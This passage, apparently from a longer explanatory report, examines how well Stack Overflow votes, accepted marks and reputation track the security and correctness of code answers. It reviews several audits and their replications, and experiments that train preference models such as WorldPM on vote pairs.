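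The insecure answers may have received more votes partly because they were slightly older on the whole and had more time to collect them. The difference in age was small, however, with a Cliff's delta of 0.07. This measure of effect size runs from −1 to 1, and researchers usually call absolute values below 0.147 negligible. Chen and colleagues also point to the appeal of simple fixes for common errors.

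The pattern is similar within the largest topic, SSL/TLS, where insecure answers averaged a score of 18 and secure ones 7, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.24). Scores differed significantly only for random numbers, with averages of 21 and 1, a p-value of 0.04 and a large effect size. But this topic made up 2% of the sample, about 30 answers. The team also tested scores six times, once overall and once per topic. If there were no real differences, six independent tests would have about a one in five chance of producing at least one p-value that low.

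The data indicate that scores fail to separate secure answers from insecure ones, which makes them a poor security label. This is different from finding that voters generally prefer insecure code, in which case a higher score would suggest that an answer is less secure.

The averages matter if a developer samples answers in proportion to their scores, because the few very popular answers would then appear repeatedly. Insecure answers make up only 45% of this sample but hold about 70% of its points (644 × 14, against 785 × 5), so this method would over-represent them. Votes could therefore be harmful here even if they are merely uninformative in another pipeline.

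It is less clear what the audit means for preference pairs, which compare answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues compared answers across many questions, some with far more readers than others, so a secure answer with 3 votes may still be the favourite in a quiet thread. A better test would compare secure and insecure answers within each thread. For another purpose, Spangher and colleagues compared answers that had won a bounty (a reward of reputation points) only with other answers to the same question. This controls for the question's topic, difficulty and age but, as they warn, not for the head start of early answers.

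### What a filter would do to this sample

Chen and colleagues didn't try out any filters, but their counts are detailed enough to work out what some simple ones would have done. The percentages in this table are calculated from those counts:

| Answers kept | Number | Insecure | Share insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,429 | 644 | 45.1% |
| Accepted only | 536 | 239 | 44.6% |
| Not accepted | 893 | 405 | 45.4% |
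| Author has at least 20,000 reputation | 208 | 71 | 34.1% |
| Author has less | 1,221 | 573 | 46.9% |

Keeping only accepted answers would discard more than 60% of the sample but lower the insecure share by only half a percentage point, which is little better than discarding the same number of answers at random.

Reputation is a better filter than votes. Stack Overflow calls users with at least 20,000 points "trusted users" and lets them edit or delete other people's posts. Keeping only their answers would reduce the insecure share from 45.1% to 34.1%, but it would also discard 85% of the data, including 648 of the 785 secure answers. Since about a third of the remaining answers would still be insecure, the developer would need another check anyway.

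The counts are not enough to repeat the calculation for a minimum score. The p-value of 0.97 suggests that a moderate threshold would barely change the insecure share. A very high threshold could raise it if the most popular answers are disproportionately insecure, as the averages weakly suggest.

*How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) gives inconsistent figures for trusted users, so the size of the reputation effect is uncertain. If all 1,429 answers were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 34.1% and 46.9% less than once in a thousand times. But the paper's introduction reports that 26 of 72 answers from trusted users were insecure, or 36%. That shrinks the gap to about 9 points, which chance would produce about one time in eight. The abstract on the conference website gives a third figure, 38%, and slightly different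 totals of 781 secure and 648 insecure answers. The team may have revised its labels between versions. All three figures are below the overall 45%, so reputation probably carries some signal.

The answers also aren't independent. Each contains code with a near-copy in the collection, and 109 users had reused their own snippets in several answers. The user with the nine insecure snippets had 17,700 points, placing them in the top 2% of the site. If they had earned a little more reputation, several insecure answers would have moved into the trusted group at once. A difference based on a few hundred answers from a smaller number of people is less certain than the usual formulas imply.

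Topic might also explain the link between reputation and security. If trusted users answer fewer questions about certificates, their answers will look safer even if they are no more careful than anyone else. In SSL/TLS, users who posted insecure answers had a slightly higher average reputation than those who posted secure ones (15,695 against 14,447), though the difference wasn't significant. A reputation filter that worked by removing this topic would leave a model with fewer examples of how to handle certificates properly.

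Reputation is also a doubtful measure of skill. Men on Stack Overflow have on average about twice the reputation of women. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026) used human raters and language models as judges and found no significant difference in quality between men's and women's answers. They attribute the reputation gap mainly to activity, meaning how many questions and answers people write. A reputation threshold therefore partly selects people who post a lot.

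The sample's largest group of secure code also makes the votes hard to interpret. It consists of 65 near-identical snippets meant to help Android apps log in to Facebook. Askers accepted only 18 of those answers, and Chen and colleagues found that most of the 65 were relevant to the question but couldn't solve the problem, so voters had good reason to ignore them. If useless answers are more common among the secure ones, they lower the secure scores, and voters may be a little better at recognising security than the comparison suggests. A fairer test would include only answers that work.

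The shares also depend on when the audit is done, because users edit and delete answers. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025) describes audits repeated on later data, some with very different results.

### From the website into apps

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, looked for Stack Overflow code in 1,305,820 free Android apps from Google Play. They started from all posts with the Android tag up to March 2016 and identified 1,360 distinct snippets in answers as security-related. Two reviewers labelled the snippets, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 420 (31%) to be insecure. Another 342 turned out not to concern security. Without those, the insecure share is 41%, close to the 45% in Chen and colleagues' sample.

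For code in questions, the team trained a simple classifier on these labels. In its best test run, it caught 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones. The team then converted the snippets and the apps into a common form and searched for matches in structure, constants and the names of security functions.

Security-related code from Stack Overflow appeared in 200,672 of the apps studied, or 15.4%, and nearly all of these contained at least one insecure snippet. The affected apps included 4,243 in the finance category. Most of the affected apps contained the same snippet, which defines a trust manager, the part of a Java program that is supposed to check certificates, but leaves it empty, so every certificate passes. This snippet appeared in 180,388 apps, and all the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941.

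An empty trust manager contains almost nothing to compare, so Fischer and colleagues identified it by the standard names of its empty methods. Code from a developer who had learned the same trick from a colleague or a blog would also have matched. The researchers acknowledge that code might have reached both Stack Overflow and the apps from a third source, although they think this unlikely. The figures are good evidence that such code was widespread in apps, but weaker evidence of where it came from.

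Surprisingly, code from questions matched 198,347 apps and code from answers only 40,786, with many apps matching both. People often include faulty code in a question because they want help with it. A training set made of whole threads, like the one for StarCoder 2, contains this code too, and a filter on answer scores would not assess its quality.

Fischer and colleagues found that secure snippets in answers came from posts with an average score of 4.8, and insecure ones from posts with an average of 4.4. Two years later, Chen and colleagues reported the opposite of this tiny difference, with averages of 5 for secure and 14 for insecure, even though Fischer worked on both studies and the rules were similar. Chen and colleagues covered Java more broadly. A few popular posts can also easily decide which average is higher, so the rank test by Chen and colleagues is more informative than either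 pair of averages.

Developers seemed to use popular answers slightly more. The team ranked the insecure snippets by the number of apps in which they appeared. Among snippets from answers, the top quarter had an average score of 7.2 and the bottom quarter 6.4. The difference in views was larger, at about 11,900 against 7,800. Developers may simply copy the answers that more people read, with the score having little effect of its own.

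### Are voters being asked the wrong question?

The voters have a reasonable defence. Stack Overflow tells people to upvote useful answers. It doesn't ask them to certify that the code is secure, and most of them couldn't. If an answer solved the problem for 300 people, a score of 300 accurately records its usefulness. On this view, any mistake lies with the dataset builder who treats the score as a measure of anything else.

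Usefulness also depends on circumstances that auditors can't see in the code. A developer testing a program on their own machine may not have a proper certificate yet and may sensibly skip the certificate check temporarily. Meng and colleagues quote a poster who wanted a quick solution "for debugging purposes only". Another user pointed out that a lot of such code ends up in finished products, which earlier research had also found. In Chen and colleagues' sample, two askers wanted Java code for different modes of the same cipher, one of which is insecure. The same experienced user gave each of them the code they asked for without mentioning the difference. Voters who upvoted both answers were rewarding correct replies to the questions.

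Comments are also a better place for warnings than votes because, unlike a downvote, a comment can explain what is wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a 2011 question about encrypting text, whose asker accepted an answer that used DES, an obsolete cipher. Commenters later pointed out the weakness, and in 2013 someone posted a secure alternative. Insecure SSL/TLS answers also had more comments than secure ones (Cliff's delta of 0.20, a small effect), and some of the additional comments may well be warnings. A human reader can therefore get good advice from an answer and its comments together, even when the code alone is bad advice.

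That defence would be stronger if warnings were more common. Chen and colleagues examined their largest group of insecure code, 32 near-copies of a snippet that trusts every certificate. One answer included its own warning, and six had at least one comment about the problem. The other 25 had neither. Askers had accepted 13 of the 32. *A UK Case Study on Cybersecurity Education and Accreditation* (2019) describes another answer, which recommends disabling protection against request forgery and had no critical comments when the researchers checked. Such comments may be more common on the most popular answers, where more people would see them, but readers can't count on finding them.

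Existing warnings don't seem to have much effect on votes or copying. Fischer and colleagues report that insecure answers with a warning had an average score of 15.5, compared with 6.2 for those without one, and that snippets with warnings turned up in more apps. Answers with many readers collect more votes, copies and warnings, so these figures don't show that warnings make code more attractive. The two averages are also inconsistent with the average of 4.4 that the same table gives for all insecure answers, since an overall average can't be lower than the averages of both its parts. The figures for warnings probably cover a different set of answers, perhaps only those whose code appeared in apps.

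A training-data pipeline that keeps answers and scores but drops the comments removes the warnings and keeps the votes those answers received despite them. Some researchers have instead treated comments as the more useful signal. *SOSecure* (2025) describes an earlier tool, DiCoS, that finds insecure snippets from what users say about them. SOSecure also uses such discussions to help a language model repair code.

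### Correct use of a library

Voters should judge correctness better than security, since they can run the code. In *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2018) applied a demanding standard of correctness, checking whether answers used programming interfaces (the functions a library offers to other programs) as the library requires. A snippet can run without errors on the voter's computer and still fail this test.

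*Are Online Code Examples Reliable?*, an earlier draft of the study, describes a programmer who wants to write data to a file and finds two answers, both accepted and upvoted. The first never closes the file. This is harmless in a short program, because the operating system closes the file when the program ends, but a program that runs for weeks and opens many files may eventually be unable to open more. The second answer closes the file but doesn't handle errors that can occur during writing, for example when another part of the program closes the file first.

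To find such cases automatically, the team searched more than 380,000 Java projects on GitHub for calls to 100 popular functions and extracted the recurring patterns, such as "open, write, close". They checked these patterns by hand against the official documentation, then flagged any Stack Overflow post whose code didn't follow the patterns. About 31% of the 217,818 posts had a possible misuse.

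Checking by hand was important because common practice among programmers is also a crowd signal and can be wrong. The draft mentions a Java class for writing text to files, which programs should close in a way that works even after an error. Only 17% of the GitHub code that closed it did so properly, so following the majority would have led the team to mark the careful answers as anomalies.

The 31% includes false alarms. According to class slides on the paper by Pereira (2018), two of the researchers inspected 400 flagged posts and judged that 289 could harm a program if copied unchanged. If that rate holds for all flagged posts, about 22% of the whole sample has a real problem, not counting any that the tool missed. Chuniversiteit's *Are code examples on an online Q&A forum reliable?*, a blog summary, attributes some of the false alarms to answers that gave the missing step in words or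 split their code into several blocks. It also reports that crashes were the likely result in 76% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that accepted or upvoted posts are "not necessarily more reliable" than others. But in Pereira's slides, possible misuse appeared in 29% of posts that an asker had accepted or other programmers had endorsed, and in 34% of the rest. With so many posts, chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 5 points. Acceptance or endorsement is therefore a sign of correct use, but a weak one. A filter that kept only accepted or endorsed posts would lower the share with possible misuse from 31% to 29%. Even this small advantage may depend on the choice of functions and patterns. In the draft, which used a different sample of 31,801 posts, the shares were 51% for accepted or endorsed posts and 50% for the others, with no strong link between score and misuse.

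The results for security and for correct use are therefore more similar than one might expect, probably because neither an unchecked certificate nor an unclosed file shows up in a quick test. Voters may still be able to recognise code that doesn't run at all, which these audits didn't measure.

### Newer audits and answers written by AI

*GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches* (2025) is more favourable to voters. It counted errors in Stack Overflow code and tested which features of a post predicted them. The study concluded that the community does seem to pay more attention to better code, and that accepted answers tend to have higher scores. Longer code had more errors, as one would expect, and code in threads with many answers also tended to have more. This casts some doubt on the rule used for StarCoder 2's training data, which required at least three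 answers per question, though the link may come from harder questions attracting more attempts.

Amendola and colleagues also tested the accepted mark, by having language models choose the best answer to each question and comparing the choice with the asker's. The two agreed 47% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. The questions averaged only slightly more than two answers each, so random choices would have agreed with the asker somewhere between 43% and 50% of the time. The weakest model therefore did about as well as chance, and the best did clearly better. In a separate comparison, the best models agreed with human judges up to 76% of the time, so the models' choices are some evidence of quality. When a model disagrees with the asker, either may be right, though the model sees only the text and the asker knows which answer worked on their own computer.

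The audits from 2017 to 2019 cover answers that people wrote before ChatGPT. Newer answers may be partly AI-written. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) measured how closely users' answers to 54,575 Stack Overflow questions resembled those generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Some were very similar. The researchers stress that this is consistent with AI use but doesn't prove that any particular answer came from a chatbot.

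AI-written answers are not obviously worse than users' answers. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) cites a 2023 comparison on privacy questions from Stack Overflow, in which 74% of users' answers and 71% of ChatGPT's were accurate, and models have improved a great deal since then. The bigger problem may be how people judge the answers. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) studied ChatGPT's answers to the site's questions. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* cites it for the finding that many developers prefer those answers, despite their uneven quality, because they are well expressed. If voters share this preference, AI-written answers could get more votes than their code deserves.

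## The audits repeated on later data

Most of the audits described so far examined a copy of Stack Overflow from a single date, usually between 2016 and 2018. Users have since edited some of the answers in those copies, deleted others and posted many more. A link between votes and security might have appeared or disappeared in that time.

### What a snapshot leaves out

The company behind Stack Overflow releases a copy of all the site's posts every quarter. A training set built from one copy contains the text and score each answer had on the day the copy was made.

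*Stack Overflow Meets Replication* gives an example in C or C++. The snippet, posted in January 2013, had three weaknesses: it never closed two files and never released some memory. Nobody had edited it by December 2018. By July 2020 someone had fixed both file errors but not the memory error. A model trained on the 2018 copy would therefore be trained on code with all three weaknesses, instead of the one left in the 2020 copy. An edit doesn't reset the score, so votes for the faulty version now count towards the repaired one.

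Code can also become insecure without being edited. Answers that used TLS 1.0, for example, became insecure when researchers broke the protocol. A newer version of a checking tool may also flag code that an older version passed. A repeated audit may therefore give a different result because the posts changed, or only because the way of judging them did.

### Which studies were worth repeating

Security researchers Alfusainey Jallow and Sven Bugiel searched the literature from 2005 to 2023 and found 42 studies of insecure or faulty code on Stack Overflow. Only four used the edit history of posts, and only one discussed how later changes might affect its own results. Jallow and Bugiel then repeated six of the studies on copies of the site from 2022 or 2023, and four gave significantly different results.

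The researchers chose the six studies largely for practical reasons. They left out studies in which people had labelled the code by hand, since new reviewers might judge differently, and studies whose programs or data they couldn't get. The audit by Chen and colleagues is not among the six. None of the repetitions compared scores with security. The repetitions provide new evidence about the accepted mark and reputation, but none about votes themselves.

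### Python: a large fall that is hard to explain

*Snakes in Paradise?* (Rahman, Farhana and Imtiaz, 2019) searched 44,966 answers about Python for calls to functions that programmers are known to use insecurely. All the answers came from threads that Python projects on GitHub had linked to, so developers had evidently used these threads. The most common problem was code injection, in which a program can run text that an attacker supplies.

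About 7.1% of the answers contained insecure code, and 18.1% of the 10,861 questions had at least one such answer. The share was 9.8% among the 7,444 accepted answers, which implies about 6.6% among the rest. In this sample, an accepted answer was therefore roughly one and a half times as likely to be insecure as one that was not accepted. Accepted answers may contain more code, which would give the search more chances to find insecure code. Whatever the reason, keeping only accepted answers would have raised the insecure share.

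The share of questions with an insecure answer fell from 18.1% in the original data to 4.9% in the 2022 data, and the share of insecure accepted answers fell from 9.8% to 2.2%. Jallow and Bugiel had first run the original program on the original data and reproduced the published numbers, so a faulty copy of the method doesn't explain the apparent improvement.

Still, the size of the drop is odd. The percentages correspond to about 1,970 affected questions in 2018 and 590 in 2022. The sample grew by only 1,234 questions, so new questions can't explain much of the drop. Even if all of them had been clean and the old ones hadn't changed, the share would still have been 16%. Either users repaired or deleted insecure code in well over a thousand threads, many of the affected threads dropped out of the sample, or there was a counting error.

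The snippet counts point to the last possibility. The number of snippets with code injection rose from 2,319 to 5,734 although far fewer questions were affected, an average of nearly ten such snippets per affected question. The total number of snippets fell by more than half, while the number of answers rose by 61%. Jallow and Bugiel don't explain either change.

The 2.2% figure is therefore not reliable evidence that askers have become better judges of security. That conclusion would also require the 2022 figure for answers that weren't accepted, which the paper doesn't give.

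The finding on reputation is easier to trust. Rahman and colleagues compared the reputation of users who had posted insecure Python code with that of users who hadn't, after adjusting for the advantage of long membership. The effect size (Cliff's delta) was negligible both times, at 0.01 in the original study and 0.03 in the repetition. (The paper prints the repetition's p-value as 6.2, which is impossible for a probability, but the effect size supports the finding without it.) *Share, But Be Aware* (2019) found a similar result outside Stack Overflow. Of the 5,822 Python Gists it examined, which are short pieces of code shared on GitHub, 31% had possible security problems, with no significant relation to the author's reputation.

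### C and C++: the tool changed more than the website

In *A Study of C/C++ Code Weaknesses on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) scanned 646,716 snippets and every earlier version of each with Cppcheck, which looks for errors in C and C++ code without running it. (This is not the Zhang team that studied the misuse of Java libraries.) Cppcheck reported a weakness in at least one version of 11,748 snippets. The researchers checked 100 of the reported weaknesses by hand, and 85 were real.

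Scores weren't useful for identifying answers with weaknesses. The median score was 0 or 1 regardless of the number of weaknesses, and the team concluded that scores didn't differ between answers with more and fewer weaknesses. They report a p-value of 0.01, which would normally count as significant, so they may have meant that the correlation was too weak to matter.

They also found 73% of the weaknesses in answers that askers hadn't accepted, but most answers are never accepted. The unaccepted share was 83% in the Python sample and 62% in Chen and colleagues' Java sample. Without the same figure for C and C++, the 73% doesn't show whether accepted answers were safer, less safe or no different.

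The results for edits were more hopeful. Of the weak snippets revised once, 30% ended up with fewer weaknesses, as did 42% of those revised three or more times. Fewer snippets got worse than improved. But 69% of the weak snippets had never been revised.

When the study was repeated, the improvement rates fell to 3% and 7%, and the number of weak snippets rose from 11,748 to 30,254. Jallow and Bugiel conclude that Stack Overflow now has proportionally more vulnerable C and C++ code. However, they used a newer version of Cppcheck, reasonably arguing that anyone doing the study in 2022 would have done the same. They also had to drop a step that guessed each snippet's programming language, because the old version of the program used for it was no longer available.

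The extended version of *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* includes the counts needed to separate the effect of the tool from that of the data. The percentages below are calculated from them, as a share of all snippets with at least five lines:

| Version of Cppcheck | Weak snippets, 2018 data | Weak snippets, 2022 data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.86 (older) | 16,533 (2.3%) | 20,450 (2.2%) |
| 2.13 (newer) | 24,699 (3.4%) | 30,254 (3.2%) |

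With either version, the share of weak snippets fell slightly between 2018 and 2022. The apparent deterioration comes from the newer tool and the missing language step, which raised the count on the original data from 11,748 to 16,533. The number of weak snippets on the website grew mainly because the total amount of code did.

The drop in improvement rates has a similar problem. The number of improved snippets fell from 1,218 to 221, but old versions stay on record, so four more years of editing can't undo that many past repairs unless users deleted most of the repaired answers or broke them again. A change in what the tool flags as a weakness is a much more likely cause. The share of weak snippets that nobody had revised rose only modestly, from 69% to 81%.

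Few get repaired, seemingly because few people notice the problem and bother to fix it. Hostility to corrections doesn't seem to be the cause. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed fixes to 40 weak answers, the answerers or the site's reviewers approved 25. Some of the rejections were about form, for example that the change belonged in a comment.

The two rounds appear to disagree about reputation. In the original, the median reputation was 5,358 for contributors of code versions without weaknesses, 1,760 for those with one weakness, and 376 for those with eight or more. In the repetition, reputation explained only 0.1% of the variation in the number of weaknesses. But that figure measures how well a straight line fits, and reputation is so unevenly spread that a few users with hundreds of thousands of points can make the fit poor even when medians differ threefold. The original finding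 that weak code comes more often from newcomers may still hold.

### Accepted answers and the Dicos tool

The repetition most relevant to the accepted mark is also the least reliable. *Dicos* (Hong, Woo and Lee, 2021) tried to find insecure code from how people edit it. Its tool compares the oldest and newest versions of an answer and looks for three kinds of change: the removal of a risky function, a change to the order of the program's steps or the conditions for running them, and new wording about security in the text or comments. If it finds at least two, it treats the edit as a security fix and labels the old version insecure.

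Among 668,520 edited answers about C, C++ and Android, the tool labelled 1.67% of the accepted ones and 1.99% of the others as insecure. Hong and colleagues concluded the two groups were almost the same. In the repeat audit, the shares were 7.72% and 6.61%, so accepted answers looked slightly worse.

The new figures can't support any conclusion about askers. When Jallow and Bugiel checked a sample of the flagged answers by hand, only 11% were really insecure, compared with 91% in the original evaluation. That is about eight false alarms for every real case, so false alarms could easily explain a gap of one percentage point between two groups. The figures also conflict with the rest of the paper, which gives the overall share of insecure answers as 2.9%, a number that should lie between the shares for the two groups but doesn't.

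It isn't clear that the newer data caused the change. When Jallow and Bugiel ran the published program on the old data, it flagged 26,550 answers, more than twice the 12,458 that Hong and colleagues had reported. On the new data it flagged 30,359, only 14% more. Jallow and Bugiel attribute the loss of precision to how code on the site has evolved. But they had also found several bugs in the program and steps that were only partly implemented, and Hong and colleagues didn't reply to their questions about the counts. The published program may well differ from the one that produced the original results.

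Even a perfect version of Dicos could only find insecure code that somebody has already edited, so it would not measure exactly how many answers are insecure. If accepted answers attract more attention, users will find and fix more of their mistakes, and Dicos will count more of those answers as insecure. It will count an accepted answer as safe if nobody ever noticed its dangerous line. Dicos also labels the old version of the code, while a training set built from the current text would often contain the repaired version.

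### Java cryptography: old mistakes that stayed

The two studies whose results held are both about security functions in Java. The 2017 audit by Fischer and colleagues traced snippets into Android apps. A 2019 follow-up, *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, used a larger set of labelled snippets to recommend safer code.

Jallow and Bugiel couldn't rerun either study, because the classifiers were unavailable and other parts no longer worked. Instead, they checked whether later edits had made the old labels wrong. They found 2,370 of the first study's labelled snippets on the site, of which 687 were insecure. Between 2016 and 2023, users fixed nine of the insecure snippets, or 1.3%. Of the 16,343 snippets in the second study, only eight would have needed a different label five years later.

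Users made 331 edits to the code in the first group, but 256 of these were cosmetic, such as renaming a variable. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that repairs are rare because few people know enough about cryptography to spot a mistake and correct it.

This is good evidence that insecure Java answers are seldom repaired, but weaker evidence that the overall results are unchanged, because nobody labelled the answers posted since the 2016 data. Jallow and Bugiel counted tags such as "encryption" and "ssl" and estimated that the number of posts on these subjects had grown by 88% over that period. They also kept the original definition of insecure code, so a method that was acceptable in 2016 but had become unsafe by 2023 would still have counted as secure.

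### When an answer goes out of date

A score is a running total, so it responds slowly when good advice turns bad. Suppose an answer collects 190 points while its method is sound. Then a library changes, the code stops working, and someone posts a replacement that reaches 40 points. Leaving acceptance aside, the formula that Askell and colleagues used at Anthropic gives the old answer a grade of 8 and the new one a grade of 5. If the new answer stayed at 40 points, the old one would have to lose 169 before the new one had the higher grade. Readers who find that the old code fails may downvote it, but many will scroll down without voting.

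To find out how often voters turn against outdated answers, researchers would need to compare the votes each answer received before and after its method became obsolete. Jallow and Bugiel tracked edits and comments but not scores, so their data can show whether people noticed problems, but not whether they changed their votes.

Users do seem to notice security problems. An automatic classifier judged that about 8% of the site's 49 million comments concerned security, and the share rose steadily over the years. These comments appeared on 3.1 million posts, only 3% of which had also received an edit whose description mentioned security. The real proportion of repairs is probably higher, because about two thirds of edits have no description, and the classifier relies on keywords and may flag harmless comments. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that many warnings have not led to changes in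 the code. Jallow and Bugiel mention that users have discussed adding a caution flag to posts with outdated security measures, which would at least put the warning where a training pipeline could read it.

It isn't clear that dropping old answers would help for C and C++. Hong and colleagues found that about 2% of edited answers were insecure in every year from 2008 to 2020. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the share of weak snippets doubled between 2008 and 2018, so by their measure the oldest code was the safest. But neither tool was designed to recognise obsolete advice, so an answer can pass both and still recommend a function that no longer exists.

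The edit history eases the worry that old votes were cast on text that has since changed. For C and C++ snippets with weaknesses, most edits came early, and the latest version had been up much longer than the earlier ones. If votes arrive at a fairly steady rate, most of them probably went to roughly the text that a training set contains.

### How much depends on the detector

The share of insecure code varies more between methods than between years. In *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019) reviewed by hand 72,483 snippets that had appeared in at least one GitHub project. They found 99 vulnerable snippets (0.14%), many of them still uncorrected on the site. In the original study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, Cppcheck flagged about 2% of C and C++ answers with code. Hong and colleagues ran Dicos on posts up to the same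 month as Verdi and colleagues' data. It flagged 7,241 answers, compared with 69 from the hand review, but missed 14 of the 36 hand-flagged answers that had an edit history.

These methods measure slightly different things, and the hand review covered only certain snippets and kinds of weakness. Even so, a dataset builder estimating how much insecure C++ a filter lets through could get very different answers depending on the method.

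The remaining repeated audit is a JavaScript study by Campos and colleagues, which reported that every one of 336,643 snippets from accepted answers broke at least one coding rule. About 83% of the violations were matters of style, such as a missing semicolon. Jallow and Bugiel reran the analysis on the original data and found that 45% of the snippets had broken no rule. The checking program had failed to read them, which is common with fragments of code, and the study had counted each failure as a violation.

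Some results hold despite these differences. In Java, Python, C and C++, no audit has found that accepted answers are much safer than others, even though the audits used different methods, including human reviewers, text searches and edit histories. Insecure code also tends to stay insecure, as measured by repairs to Java cryptography code and revisions of C and C++ code. The findings on reputation are less consistent. They show no visible link to security in Python, a modest one in Chen and colleagues' Java sample, and a disputed one in C and C++.

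Comparing accepted answers with other answers is a safer way to judge a crowd signal than using either percentage alone, provided that both groups come from the same copy of the site and go through the same detector. Many errors then affect both groups equally. The comparison still fails if the errors depend on how much attention an answer gets, as Dicos's errors do.

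## Training experiments with votes and stars

The audits found that scores and accepted marks barely separate secure answers from insecure ones. A model may still learn something useful from votes on millions of answers, even if votes are too weak a signal to judge a single answer. Several teams have trained models on votes or stars and measured the results.

The largest of these experiments supports using votes as quality labels. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes preference models trained for Alibaba's Qwen team on about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. Anthropic used 5.8 million pairs in 2021.

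### How votes become ratings

For each question, the team picked two answers at random and labelled the higher-scoring one as better, counting an accepted mark as one extra upvote. Answers with equal scores couldn't be paired. Most Stack Exchange questions have only one answer, and many answers have no votes, so the pairs come from the busier threads.

In the certificate example, the insecure answer wins by 14 votes to 5. If the asker accepts the careful answer, its count rises only to 6, so the label stays the same. Anthropic's formula produced a tie in this case. The asker's acceptance therefore has less effect in WorldPM, though it can still decide between two answers that nobody has voted on.

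The model learns from these labels through the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank things by comparing them two at a time. The model gives each answer a rating *r*, and the difference between two ratings determines the probability that one answer is better:

```text
P(A is better than B) = sigmoid( r_A − r_B )
loss = −ln P(the answer with more votes is better)
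```

If both answers have the same rating, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the model rates the voters' choice 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it rates that answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, so the pairs in which it rated the voters' choice far below the other answer change it most.

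Random mistakes in the votes do limited harm here because they push the ratings in different directions and mostly cancel out, but a consistent bias remains in the ratings. Suppose that among pairs that are otherwise alike, the answer that skips certificate checks wins 60% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the model also predicts 60%, which it does by rating that answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher. Developers commonly use such models to pick the highest-rated of several chatbot answers. If two answers differ only in the certificate check, the insecure one then wins every time, even though voters preferred it only 60% of the time.

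The rank test by Chen and colleagues suggests that votes split roughly evenly on security. If they do, the two ratings are equal, and another factor, such as length, determines the outcome.

### Which votes teach the most

To choose a source, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. They also tried individual parts of Stack Exchange. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each model rated the better answer higher, so guessing would score 50%.

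| Source of the votes | Questions with checkable answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 57.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Reddit | 59.4 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.1 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Stack Overflow only | 63.0 | 83.3 | 74.9 |
| Mathematics forum only | 62.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |

(The first column is an average over tests in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. RewardBench and RM-Bench are two public collections of tests for preference models.)

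Stack Exchange did best by a wide margin, which the team attributes to its stricter moderation. Surprisingly, a model trained only on votes about mathematics did about as well as one trained only on votes about programming. These results are averages, so the two models could still differ on code alone, but they seem to have learned mostly what a good answer looks like in general, and less about the mistakes programmers make.

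Training on some of the votes led models to prefer wrong answers. The team had an existing preference model check the Stack Exchange pairs, then trained new models only on pairs where it disagreed with the voters. On the questions with checkable answers, these models picked the correct answer just 35% to 36% of the time, well below chance. Such pairs are presumably a minority, since training on all the pairs gives a useful model. Wang and colleagues argue for keeping them because they see them as genuine preferences that conflict with others. That makes sense for a model of what people like, but a developer who wants working code has less reason to keep them.

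The size of the score gap within a pair hardly mattered either. The team grouped pairs by gap (1–2, 3–5, 6–10, and 11 or more). On the checkable questions, all four groups scored between 59.3% and 60.5%. On RewardBench, the group with the smallest gap scored lowest, at 79.9% against 84% to 86% for the others. On RM-Bench, the same group scored highest, at 75.2%, compared with 71.1% for the group with the widest gap.

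A win by 11 votes is no more informative than a win by one. A wide gap often reflects an early start or a busy thread. The finding supports keeping quiet threads in the training data, but their labels are easier to manipulate because one or two votes can decide them.

### Recognising code that works

The tests of correctness are MBPP-Plus and HumanEvalPack. Both contain programming problems with pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect. The team trained models of three sizes and measured their loss on these tests as the number of vote pairs grew.

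The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, didn't improve on either test. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on MBPP-Plus but got worse on HumanEvalPack, which is harder. Only the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving on both. It also kept improving on the team's other tests with definite answers.

All three models were trained on the same votes, so the votes alone can't explain the difference. The largest model had probably learned a good deal about code in its earlier training, and then learned from the votes that readers want code that works. This would also explain why votes on mathematics worked nearly as well. A model of that size may well have learned that `verify=False` is dangerous, too, but this would affect its ratings only if the votes favored safe code, and the audits give little reason to think they do.

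One example shows the large model correcting a human choice. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, someone had asked for a short script to copy the text of the link under the mouse pointer. The visitor preferred the shorter script, which looks for the link like this:

```javascript
var link = $("hoveredElement").text();
```

No such element exists, so the script copies nothing. The other script is longer and works. WorldPM scored the working script 1.42 and the broken one −0.66, which under the Bradley-Terry formula gives the working script an 89% probability of being preferred. Wang and colleagues picked this example, so it shows that the model can favor working code but not how often it does.

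### How much votes add to other data

After training a preference model on votes, developers usually fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further on comparisons made for the purpose. The team fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on three public datasets, each time with and without the earlier training on votes. The figures are again percentages of pairs ranked correctly, adjusted for length and formatting.

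| Fine-tuning data | Pairs | MBPP-Plus, without → with votes | RM-Bench code, without → with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 70.5 → 78.8 | 60.8 → 69.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 75.0 → 79.5 | 67.3 → 70.2 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 82.3 → 82.4 | 72.2 → 73.5 |

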